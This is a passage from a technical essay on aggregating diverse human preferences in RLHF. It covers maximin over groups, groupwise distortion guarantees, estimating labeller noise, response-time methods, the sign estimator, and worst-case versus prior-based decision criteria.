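MaxMin-RLHF has this problem. Bradley-Terry fitting determines only the differences between a group's scores, so the zero point of each reward model is arbitrary. But the maximin step compares the levels of these scores across groups. Unless the developer fixes the zero points, a group may have the lowest score only because of where training happened to put its reward model's zero point.

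The same problem affects a lemma by Mukherjee and colleagues that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, which is roughly the group with the weakest preferences. This can't be true on every scale, because adding a constant to one group's scores can make it the worst-off or the best-off without changing its ideal policy. Where the lemma does hold, it counts against maximin, because the people who care least about the outcome decide it.

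One remedy is to measure every group's utilities from a common starting point. Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's utility as the gain over choosing between two responses at random, so a constant added to all of that person's utilities cancels out. If we measure P, Q and R by each group's gain over a random choice of the three, Q is still the best single response for the worst-off group, and adding 0.8 to the minority's utilities no longer changes that result.

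The size of the units remains a problem. Fitted scores equal utilities multiplied by β, so if two groups gain 0.3 each, and one answers with β = 5 and the other with β = 2, their scores rise by 1.5 and 0.6. Maximin would then favour the less consistent group, although both have gained the same amount. The average also depends on the units, but not on the zero points. A defender of maximin can answer that every judgement about fairness compares people somehow, and that stating the scale opens it to criticism. That reply is reasonable, but it requires the developer to state and defend a scale, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model does neither.

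### Small and noisy groups

Because maximin ignores group size, a handful of people can determine the result for millions. Defenders consider this the purpose of the objective when those people would otherwise suffer badly, but it is harder to defend when their low score is an error.

Such errors become more likely as the developer adds groups. Suppose 20 groups all have a true average utility of 0.60, and the developer estimates each with a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.51 on average. A developer using maximin would then direct training towards a group that is no worse off than the others. Small groups are the most likely to be chosen this way because their estimates are the noisiest.

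Sharing data between groups, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, reduces the error, while setting a floor on utility changes the objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average utility subject to such a floor, which limits how much any person or group may be harmed. Maximin is a special case. If the developer in the example requires the minority to get at least 0.4, the best policy gives P 40% of the time and Q 60% of the time, for an average of 0.624. Raising the floor to 0.6, the highest level that everyone can reach, leaves only Q, which is the maximin choice.

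A floor keeps a group above it from controlling the result, and the developer can see how much is lost each time it is raised. In the S and T example, any floor up to 0.60 would leave T in place and save 999 people from losing 0.39 each. But the developer still needs a common scale to define the floor.

### How the groups are drawn

The maximin choice also depends on the grouping. If the developer divides people by something unrelated to their tastes, such as whether they are left-handed, 70% of each group prefers P, and maximin chooses P just as the average does. If every person is a separate group, one person with unusual tastes can veto a response that everyone else loves. Maximin over groups therefore ranges from average utility, when there is only one group, to the minimum individual utility, when each person is a group.

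Groups that look reasonable can also fail to identify the people who need protection. Suppose the 30% who dislike P are half young experts and half older novices, while the other 70% are half young novices and half older experts. Then 30% of each group (the young, the old, the experts and the novices) dislike P. A developer who protects all four groups still chooses P, which leaves the young experts and older novices with 0.1.

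Averaging within groups has the same effect in the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues. They treat the most popular answer in each country as that country's preferred response, so people who disagree with most of their compatriots have no influence on what the model learns for their country.

Learning the groups from people's answers, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids relying on demographic categories. But the developer must still decide how many groups to look for, and if they choose too few, small groups get merged into larger ones.

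### Comparing each group with its own best policy

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, replace the comparison between groups with one inside each group. They start from the premise that a chatbot with user accounts often has some information about the person asking, from settings, custom instructions or stored memories, so it can assign responses different probabilities for different people.

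For each group g, they define a benchmark W_g*, the highest average utility the group could get if every member received the same fixed probabilities over responses, within the KL limit. The group's distortion is W_g*/W_g(π), where π is the policy people actually receive. If the majority and the minority in the P, Q, R example are the two groups, both benchmarks are 0.9, so Q has a distortion of 1.5 for each. P has a distortion of 1 for the majority and 9 for the minority. A policy that gives each group its favourite response has a distortion of 1 for both. Its average utility is 0.9, while the most any single response could achieve for the whole population is 0.66.

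If the groups don't overlap, a developer can get such a guarantee by running NLHF separately on each one. But a woman who is over 45 and a parent may belong to three groups, and she can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group removes the overlap, but it splits the data into as many as 2^K parts for K groups, which is more than a million for twenty groups.

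Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one set of response probabilities and one weight for each named group. When a person arrives, the algorithm mixes the probabilities of all the person's groups in proportion to the groups' current weights and learning rates. The person then compares one pair of responses. For each of the person's groups, the algorithm shifts probability towards the winner and increases the group's weight if the group's probabilities did better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training.

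With enough comparisons, no fixed policy within the KL limit has an average margin of more than a small ε over the learned policy in any named group. This is the defining property of maximal lotteries, applied to every group at once. If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the linearisation lemma then gives, for every group,

W_g(π) ≥ W_g*/F − 2ε/β.

As ε shrinks, each group's distortion is at most F, the factor that NLHF guarantees for the population as a whole (2.35 at β = 4.6). Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on F in general, because group membership may carry no information about what members want.

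The guarantee doesn't require groups to share a zero or a unit of utility, because it never compares one group's utility with another's. It still depends on the scale within each group, as any ratio does, and on everyone having the same β. A small group can't control the whole model, because its members' probabilities affect only its own members. Small groups do require more comparisons in total. The number required is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

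The developer must name the groups before training and must know which groups each person belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use. The benchmark covers only the named groups. In the example with young experts and older novices, giving everyone P satisfies the guarantee for the young, the old, the experts and the novices, because P is the best fixed response for each of these groups. The people left with 0.1 are protected only if the developer also names combinations of age and expertise as groups.

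A guarantee for several overlapping groups does not always extend to the whole population either. Suppose three equally common types of people all want response A, and the policy gives A only to the second type. If one group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third, each group gets half of what it could have, a distortion of 2. The whole population gets only a third, a distortion of 3. The groups do better because both include the second type. The developer can prevent this by making the whole population one of the named groups.

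Measuring a group's utility as a ratio to its own best does not guarantee the group a minimum utility. If the best available response is worth 0.2 to some group, a distortion of 1 leaves its members with 0.2, while a developer following maximin would keep trying to help them at other people's expense. Brodkey and colleagues contrast their method with one that Latham and Moharrami proposed earlier in 2026, which maximises the population's utility subject to fixed minimum levels for protected groups.

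The method also assumes that people can receive different responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues study decisions where one output affects many people, such as who receives a kidney or which charity receives donated food. There, the developer can't avoid choosing between the average and the worst-off by personalising the answer.

### A better bound for groups that agree

The factor F allows for any amount of disagreement within a group. Brodkey and colleagues prove a second bound that improves when members want the same thing. Let R_g be the average utility that members would get if each received their own favourite response, minus W_g*. With unlimited data,

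W_g(π) ≥ W_g* − (F − 1) · R_g.

The proof applies the linearisation lemma to how far each response falls short of a person's favourite, rather than to the response's utility. If every member of a group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the model to choose it every time, R_g is zero and the group's distortion is 1. The bound is therefore lower when developers choose groups that predict people's tastes.

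Partial agreement also improves the guarantee. Suppose 90% of a group value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 10% value x at 0 and y at 1. The benchmark is 0.9 and R_g is 0.1. At β = 4.6, the new bound guarantees an average of at least 0.77, twice the 0.38 that F alone guarantees. The new bound is better whenever R_g is less than W_g*/F.

A tight KL limit can make R_g large even in a unanimous group, since it may prevent the policy from reaching the shared favourite. If the named groups include the whole population, the same inequality applies to the population. Ordinary NLHF therefore does much better than its worst case whenever people largely agree.

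### Coffee and the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low to middling coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The algorithm received one simulated comparison from each person in the training data, and the researchers measured utility from the ratings of people outside the training data.

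In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to why the sky is blue while playing sixteen characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. Two of the answers were false. The researchers combined separate ratings by the same character into 1,497 artificial respondents.

The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many training runs. Simulated labellers made no errors here, apart from breaking ties at random.

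| Method | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal probability for every response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got about 93% of its benchmark with GLHF and 78% with NLHF. The 95% interval for the difference in distortion runs from 0.15 to 0.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The third row, which uses the same algorithm as the first but ignores the groups, shows that the gain comes from knowing which group each person belongs to. GLHF also did well on average, with a distortion of 0.99 for the whole population, compared with 1.005 for NLHF.

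Serving coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than using NLHF. Older people, women and less expert drinkers tended to like different coffees from the rest, so moving the whole population towards its overall favourites made these groups worse off. GLHF improved the worst distortion by only 0.04 compared with random serving. In the sky study, where a random choice gives a false answer a third of the time, the improvement was 0.67.

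The results still held when the simulated labellers made errors. At β = 4, the worst distortion in the coffee study was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. At β = 1 and below, a version of GLHF that compared randomly chosen pairs did slightly worse than serving coffees at random.

The design of both studies favours a method that uses groups. The researchers chose most of the groups partly because their tastes differed from the population's, and they explored the coffee data before choosing the groups. In the sky study, the characters' attributes both defined the groups and shaped the ratings. Group labels in ordinary use may predict much less about what people want. The other methods in the table ignore groups, so the tests can't show whether GLHF is better than MaxMin-RLHF, group robust optimisation or separate training for each group.

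The low distortions don't confirm the theory either. With error-free answers F is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and at finite β the guarantee requires far more data than the coffee study had. For the 14% of respondents aged 45 or over, the formula for ε gives about 2.6 at 95% confidence, although no margin can exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.1 for this group would require about 1.4 million comparisons, even with only four responses. The method evidently works better than its guarantee on these data, but this result covers only four coffees and six answers.

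The number of responses is also the main obstacle to using the method on a real language model. GLHF stores a probability for every response to a single prompt, and the number of comparisons it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of responses. A developer could apply it to a shortlist of answers, but neither study trains a language model or tests whether what the algorithm learns about a group on one prompt applies to other prompts.

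## Can either criterion be measured from real preference data?

Neither criterion can be measured from comparisons alone. Distortion and expected average utility both depend on utilities, and a comparison shows which response a labeller prefers but not by how much. The worst-case bound F also depends on β, which comparisons don't reveal either. A developer can fill in some of the missing information by repeating questions, asking for ratings or timing answers, and more by making assumptions about the distribution of preferences.

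### Estimating β

Suppose a labeller picks x over y 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, β times the difference in utility is then ln 4, or 1.39. A β of 4.6 with a difference of 0.3 fits this rate as well as a β of 13.9 with a difference of 0.1, but F is 2.35 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. To estimate β, a developer has to measure both how consistently individual people answer and how far apart the responses are on their utility scale.

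Asking labellers the same question twice measures their consistency. If a labeller picks the better response with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people rejudged pairs of responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, which the study allowed, this corresponds to a p of 0.8, as in the example. But given sampling error alone, β times the typical difference could be between about 0.8 and 2.0. When people had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. That fits the assumption that people are less consistent when they care less, though 29 cases are too few to establish it.

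People who remember their first answer to a repeated question will seem more consistent than they are. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore gave each rater one unannounced repeat, at least eight questions after the original and with the positions of the options randomised again. The two answers matched in 8 of 12 cases. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes avoiding repeats by checking whether one person's answers about different pairs are consistent with each other. This needs many questions, because a labeller with a β of 4.6 who values three responses at 0, 0.5 and 1 would contradict themselves on only 1.6% of such triples.

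Answers from different people can't replace repeated answers from one person, because disagreement and noise can produce the same win rates. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) distinguishes each annotator's own probability of preferring a response from the average probability in the population. Suppose labellers who never err split 60–40. A developer who mistook the split for noise and assumed a typical utility difference of 0.3 would estimate β at 1.35 and F at 1.15. F is actually infinite for these labellers, so the guarantee would look much better than it is.

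Differences between annotators are easy to confuse with noise within each person, because the same formula can describe both. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the model's randomness to the biases of annotators drawn from a population. That may describe win rates well, but the bounds of Gölz and colleagues depend on the noise within each person.

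Some models estimate a separate β for each annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several, including CrowdBT, which gives less weight to annotators who seem inconsistent. These models assume that all annotators share the same underlying scores, so someone who consistently prefers what most people dislike looks unreliable.

Ratings can supply the utility scale. Labellers could rate responses from 0 to 1 and compare them in a separate task. If they chose the higher-rated response in 71.5% of pairs whose ratings differed by 0.2, β would be 4.6 on that scale. Random errors in the ratings would tend to make β look lower than it is. Money could also supply the scale. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people choose between options that come with known payments. The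 effect of an extra dollar on their choices would in principle reveal β on a dollar scale, but a dollar is not worth the same to everyone. The value of 4.6 used so far comes from an assumed 1% error rate, not from a measurement.

### The worst case for one set of rankings

A developer who has complete rankings and accepts the unit-sum assumption can calculate a worst case without knowing β. The calculation keeps the observed rankings fixed and varies only the utilities, considering those consistent with the rankings. Ebadian and colleagues illustrate it with three labellers and three responses. The table shows two sets of utilities that fit the same rankings.

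| Labeller's ranking | Values of x, y, z: case 1 | Values of x, y, z: case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| y, x, z | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| x, z, y | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| **Average** | 0.44, 0.39, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.61, 0.11 |

Suppose a rule picks x half the time, and y and z a quarter of the time each. In case 1, its average utility is 0.36 and the best response's is 0.44, a ratio of 1.23. In case 2, its average utility is 0.32 and the best response's is 0.61, a ratio of 1.91. No utilities that fit the rankings give a higher ratio, so 1.91 is the rule's distortion on this profile.

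We can be sure of this because the worst case always has a simple form. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* proves that it is enough to consider utilities where each labeller values their top r responses at 1/r each and the rest at 0, with r chosen separately for each labeller. In case 2, r is 2, 1 and 3. To test whether the distortion can exceed d, we pick a rival response and maximize its total utility minus d times the rule's total utility. This difference is a sum of one term per labeller, each linear in that labeller's utilities. Any unit-sum utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of the m simple ones, so one of the simple ones always gives the largest term.

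Plurality, Borda and Condorcet rules all choose x here. The worst case for x is that the second labeller cares only about y while the other two are indifferent between everything. Then y averages 0.56 and x averages 0.22, a ratio of 2.5. Borda's ratio has no finite bound over all profiles, but a developer who observed these rankings would know that it could not exceed 2.5 here.

A linear program finds the probabilities with the lowest distortion. The constraints initially multiply the distortion d by the probability of each response, so they aren't linear. Treating each product as a single unknown makes them linear, and dividing by d at the end recovers the probabilities. In the example, the lowest distortion is 1.54, achieved by choosing x with probability 59% and y with probability 41%.

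Across all profiles with three responses, every randomised rule has a distortion of at least 1.835 on some profile, and the best deterministic scoring rule the researchers found has a distortion of 5.5. These figures are higher because they also allow the least favourable rankings. The gap can be much larger when labellers mostly agree. If 90% of labellers rank the same response first out of ten and the other 10% all prefer the same rival, the ratio is 2.1 in the worst case, where the 90% are indifferent and the 10% care only about the rival. In the earlier example, which also had ten responses but more divided labellers, no deterministic rule could guarantee a ratio below 21.

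The calculation is fast enough for practical use. On 7,742 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection, the new linear program took a median of 0.84 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for an older one by Boutilier and colleagues. The researchers reported these running times but not the distortions, so we can't tell from this test how bad the worst case usually is on real rankings.

The linearisation lemma allows a similar calculation for noisy comparisons, without unit-sum, if the developer knows β. When x beats y with a win rate p of at least one half, the lemma gives

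p − ½ ≤ (β/4) · W(x) − s · W(y).

Since W(y) is at most 1, the left side is at least (p − ½) · W(y), and therefore

W(y) / W(x) ≤ (β/4) / (s + p − ½).

This bound equals F when p is 50%. At β = 4.6, it falls to 1.67 when p is 70% and to 1.29 when p is 90%. A response that beats every rival in at least 70% of comparisons therefore provides at least 60% of the best achievable average utility, compared with 43% under F alone.

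### Ratings and simulated populations

To estimate average-case performance, a developer needs a sample of people who have rated the same responses. The developer treats the ratings as utilities, converts some people's ratings into comparisons, and runs each rule on those comparisons. A rule's score is the average rating that the remaining people give to the response it chooses. Repeating this over many prompts and many splits of the people gives an average over the populations in the dataset, which replaces a theoretical prior. The joke ratings of Boutilier and colleagues and the coffee ratings of Brodkey and colleagues allow such tests.

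Language-model data rarely fit this design neatly. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. But each participant wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models, so the ratings seldom show what different people think of the same response. A researcher can instead compare whole models, or train a predictor to fill in the missing ratings, though the result then depends on the predictor. PRISM doesn't provide an estimate of β either. The highest-rated model automatically continued the conversation, so the choice of model isn't a separate measurement from the rating.

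Graded comparisons, such as the choice between "slightly better" and "much better" in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, are a partial substitute. They show roughly how strong a preference is, but not whether both responses were good or both were bad, which the welfare ratio depends on.

Different rules may give the same result on real data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares five versions of a small language model, four of them trained on PRISM data from differently selected or weighted groups of participants. Borda, Copeland, Bradley-Terry scores, Plackett-Luce scores and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons, all put the five versions in the same order. The Borda scores correspond to average win rates from 58% for the top-ranked version down to 44% for the untrained one. This agreement doesn't show that the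 order is right, because the comparison contains no utilities.

Researchers can also simulate people, but they have to choose the simulated preferences, and win rates don't determine which ones to use. In the earlier example, two populations rank A, X and C differently but produce the same win rates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, for pairwise comparisons by annotators with different preferences. A rule's measured performance therefore depends on which population the researcher picked from those that match the win rates.

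### What response times add

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also measure how long a labeller takes to answer each comparison. With unlimited data, this reduces distortion to 1, whereas no method that uses comparisons alone can guarantee less than F. The result depends on a specific account of how people decide.

In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, evidence about the two responses accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred response at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. The labeller answers when the walk reaches either of two boundaries, each a distance b from the start. The probability of choosing x is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2b. Labellers can have different utilities, but they must all have the same boundary distance.

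Response times are informative because they keep falling as the utility difference grows, even when the choice is already almost certain. At β = 4.6, raising the difference from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of picking the better response only from 91% to 99%, but it cuts the average response time by 40%.

The method scores each answer as +1 if the labeller chose x and −1 if they chose y, multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results over all labellers. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the expected average equal to the mean utility difference for every population. Under this weighting, an answer from a labeller with a utility difference of v has an average weight of v / tanh(bv).

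We can test this on the population on which every comparison-based rule fails, where 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and the other responses at 0, and everybody else slightly prefers the others. All the win rates are one half, but the minority answers faster, so the average weight is 1.02 for its answers and 0.43 for the majority's. The ratio of these weights is 2.35, which equals F. The weighted average is 0.013 in favour of a, which is the true difference in average utility. Detecting a difference this small takes more than 4,000 comparisons of the pair, even if b is known.

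In practice the developer has to estimate b as well. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, because these depend mainly on the distance to the boundary and much less on what people prefer. This also gives an estimate of β. To cover many responses, they assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and fit the average weights by ordinary linear regression on the weighted answers.

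In simulations with several distributions of preferences, the error of this method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. A second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for Bradley-Terry. Both errors are small, and the task has only two features, so this is weak evidence about language models. Standard preference datasets for language models also don't record response times.

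The method can go wrong if people differ in how much evidence they wait for before answering. The estimate of b then converges to the lowest boundary in the population, so a few hasty labellers can determine it for everyone. Careful labellers then appear to have weak preferences because they answer slowly. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for groups that a developer can observe, such as users of different interfaces. They also note that the error stays small if boundaries differ little.

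Reading time is probably a bigger problem for language models. Even a fixed delay before each decision makes the original estimate of b grow without limit. Echenique and colleagues correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave variable delays to future work. For long responses, they suggest including length as a feature that affects the drift. That seems unsatisfactory, because drift also affects which response people choose, and a long text may delay the answer whichever response they prefer.

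Slow answers can also have opposite causes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two responses before choosing. Annotators who disagreed with each other went back and forth between the responses more often, which suggests indecision, while those who agreed reread more often. Both take time, but only going back and forth fits the idea that slow answers reveal weak preferences.

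### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, instead use ordinary comparisons and assume that people's deviations from the average utilities are symmetric, meaning that every pattern of deviations is as common as its opposite. For example, if the utility difference between x and y is 0.3 above average for some people, it is 0.3 below average for equally many.

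Under this assumption, the response with the higher average utility always wins the majority of comparisons. If two responses have the same average, the win rate is exactly one half by symmetry, because for every person who favours one, another favours the other equally strongly. Raising one response's average utility while keeping the deviations fixed can only increase its win rate. Majority contests therefore rank responses by average utility, without cycles.

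RLHF can get this order wrong even when preferences are symmetric, if its reward model uses features. Suppose half of the labellers weight two features 2 and −1, and the other half weight them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature shouldn't affect the scores. But labellers in the first half have stronger preferences and answer more predictably, and Aouad and colleagues show that RLHF gives such people less weight. If the feature differences between responses are independent and standard normal, RLHF gives the second feature 23% as much weight as the first.

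The sign estimator replaces the usual loss function with a count of wrong predictions. Every wrong prediction counts equally, however confident the reward model was, so the best model is the one that predicts the most comparisons correctly. If the model can score each response separately and all pairs are equally common, this is Kemeny's rule. With linear features, the method recovers the direction of the average weights, and the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training.

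One test used 200 AI personas based on long interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from a helpfulness dataset. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each persona and treated their average as the truth.

| Simulated population | RLHF: pairs in the wrong order | Sign estimator: pairs in the wrong order |
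|---|---|---|
| Original personas | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Differences between personas exaggerated (scale 12) | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator also did better than the clustering method that Chakraborty and colleagues use in MaxMin-RLHF, even though clustering requires the developer to know which answers came from the same person. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to work under some asymmetry. But the test counts misordered pairs without measuring how much utility each mistake loses, and a language model supplied all the preferences.

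Recovering the order is enough only when there is no KL limit, because under a limit the gaps between scores also matter. Linear utilities avoid this problem because the direction of the average weights determines the relative sizes of all the gaps, and the developer can adjust the penalty strength to compensate for the unknown scale.

The sign estimator fails when preferences are strongly asymmetric. Aouad and colleagues criticise RLHF with an example in which 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose some larger amount. If the loss is 4, the option lowers average utility by 0.5, but at β = 1 it still wins 51.7% of comparisons. RLHF chooses it, and so does the sign estimator, which follows the majority. As the minority's loss grows, the harm to average utility grows without limit, but the option still wins more than 51% of comparisons. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.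 The sign estimator is therefore least reliable for the kind of population that first led people to doubt RLHF.

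## What are the arguments for each criterion when the population is unknown?

A worst-case criterion requires no view about which populations are likely, so it suits a developer who has no evidence about this. An average-case criterion uses such evidence, so errors in the evidence can affect its results. Decision theorists have studied this kind of choice in general, and the criteria they propose can disagree even in a small example.

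Suppose labellers never err, and 60% of them rank three responses A, B, C while the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Two quite different populations fit these rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, majority | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Population 1, minority | just under 0.75 | 0.75 | just over 0.75 |
| **Population 1, average utility** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Population 2, majority | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
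| Population 2, minority | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Population 2, average utility** | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The developer has to pick one response without knowing which population is real. In the next table, q is the probability of population 2.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: lowest average utility | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 | C |
| Minimax regret: largest shortfall from the best response | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.60 | A |
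| Distortion: largest ratio of the best response to this one | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | B |
| Expected utility if q is 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 | A |
| Lowest expected utility if q is anywhere up to 80% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | B |

### Maximin, regret and priors

Maximin selects the response whose lowest average utility across the possible populations is highest. It chooses C, which guarantees an average of 0.20, although C is 0.60 worse than A in population 1. Rawls and Harsanyi argued about maximin as a principle for people in different positions, rather than for different possible populations. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald made it a general method for decisions based on data.

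Leonard Savage suggested judging a response by its regret, the difference between the best average utility available in a population and the response's own average utility. Minimax regret selects A, whose largest regret is only 0.14 because even the best average utility in population 2 is low. Distortion uses the ratio of the two averages instead of their difference. It selects B, which achieves at least two thirds of the best average in both populations.

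A developer with a prior can compute expected utilities instead. A is best if q is below 77%, C is best if q is above 86%, and B is best in between.

If the developer can't settle on one value of q, a compromise is to choose the response whose lowest expected utility over a range of plausible values is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this criterion an axiomatic basis in 1989. Every response is worth less in population 2, so the highest q in the range always gives the lowest expected utility. The developer therefore chooses A if the range ends at 50%, B if it ends at 80% and C if it ends at 90%. The criterion is the same as expected utility when the range has only one value, and the same as maximin when the range is 0 to 100%. Caragiannis and Fehrs used a similar criterion, the worst case of average distortion over a family of priors.

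### Why distortion uses a benchmark

Maximin can't compare aggregation rules if the allowed populations include every set of utilities between 0 and 1. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 0.001 leaves all the rankings unchanged, so every rule has an average utility close to zero in some population. Regret and distortion avoid this problem by comparing the rule's choice with the best response in the same population.

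But the benchmark, and therefore the choice between A and B, can depend on which other responses are available. Suppose the labellers also rank a response D, which the minority puts first and the majority last. D's average utility is 0.30 in population 1 and 0.40 in population 2. Adding D raises the benchmark in population 2 from 0.20 to 0.40, so A's largest regret rises from 0.14 to 0.34, while B's stays at 0.30. Minimax regret now chooses B over A, although no labeller's preference between them has changed and D, with a largest regret of 0.60, isn't chosen itself. Distortion can switch for the same reason, but expected utility can't, because the expected utilities of A and B don't depend on what else is available.

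### The case for the worst case

Populations 1 and 2 predict exactly the same rankings, so a developer who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after a million error-free comparisons. More comparisons of this kind can't correct a poor prior, though enough data often does in other problems. Noisy answers would distinguish these two populations, but other pairs would remain indistinguishable. Dai and Fleisig add that people may not know their own utilities, in which case the developer can't simply ask for them.

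Users' preferences may also differ from those of labellers. According to Halpern and colleagues, a preference model has to generalise from evaluated responses to new ones, from curated prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to aggregate it.

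A distortion bound requires no description of what users want, but it holds for them only if the labellers are a representative sample. If they are not, we can calculate how much weaker the guarantee becomes. Suppose the labellers represent only 90% of users. At worst, the other 10% value the best response at 1 and the rule's choice at 0. If the best response is worth 0.6 on average to the people the labellers represent, the bound for maximal lotteries at β = 4.6 rises from 2.35 to 2.8. If it is worth only 0.1 to them, the bound rises to about 5. An average-case analysis would need a prior for the missing 10%, about whom there are no data.

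Another argument against relying on averages is that a developer's mistakes about people tend to recur. Averages are most persuasive when many independent gambles even out, but recurring mistakes may not even out, even over the huge number of prompts a language model answers. If the prior understates how much poorer students value information about grants, the model will omit it on every prompt where it matters, and the same students will lose each time.

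### The case against the worst case

A worst-case criterion may judge a method by a population that nobody has ever observed. Dai and Fleisig think worst-case utilities are reasonable to consider in an election, where there are finitely many candidates and voters, the theory assumes no noise, and ballots tend to cover all the candidates. They doubt that the definition carries over directly to RLHF, where each labeller sees a small sample from an infinite set of responses. Worst-case results have also depended heavily on theorists' assumptions. Plurality looked nearly optimal under one normalisation, and Oko and colleagues obtained a much milder bound for RLHF than the earlier exponential one when they limited the mismatch between the data and the model.

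Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the worst-case performance of random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would, with its performance on real data. Its worst-case distortion is unbounded because a few people may care enormously about something that everybody else mildly opposes. For the real data, they fit utilities to people's choices in four datasets and calculate how much the rule loses. A loss of 100% would mean doing no better than a coin toss between the two options.

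| Dataset | Average majority margin | Share of the best possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

These losses are substantial but far below the worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. The figures depend on how well the fitted utilities describe people. In a separate test on the trolley problems, such utilities predicted only 60% of held-out answers correctly, and their log loss was higher than if each answer had been given a 50% probability. The food data come from 19 people.

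Even when the worst case is realistic, it can be a poor way to choose between rules. For example, a rule could copy maximal lotteries except when some response wins at least 90% of its comparisons with every rival. In those cases, it would output the winner 56% of the time and the response with the lowest Borda score the rest of the time. At β = 4.6, the earlier bound limits such a winner's ratio to 1.29, so the rule's ratio in these cases is at most 1.29/0.56, or 2.31. The rule therefore has the same guarantee of 2.35 as maximal lotteries, although it gives a bad answer on almost half of the easiest prompts.

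Computer scientists met the same difficulty when studying caching. A computer with room for k pages in its fast memory must choose what to drop when a program requests another page. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than k times as many misses as the best plan made with hindsight. Dropping the least recently used page achieves this bound. Emptying the whole memory every time it fills up also achieves it, even though this rule never performs better than the first and usually performs much worse.

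One remedy is to let the bound depend on something measurable. In caching, real programs tend to request the same few pages repeatedly, and bounds that depend on how many different pages a program requests in a short period can distinguish rules that perform equally in the worst case. For preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's loss is at most proportional to the average distance between people's preferences and the mean preference. A developer who can estimate that distance can put a finite bound on the loss, even though random dictatorship's distortion is infinite over all populations.

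### What a prior adds and what it can miss

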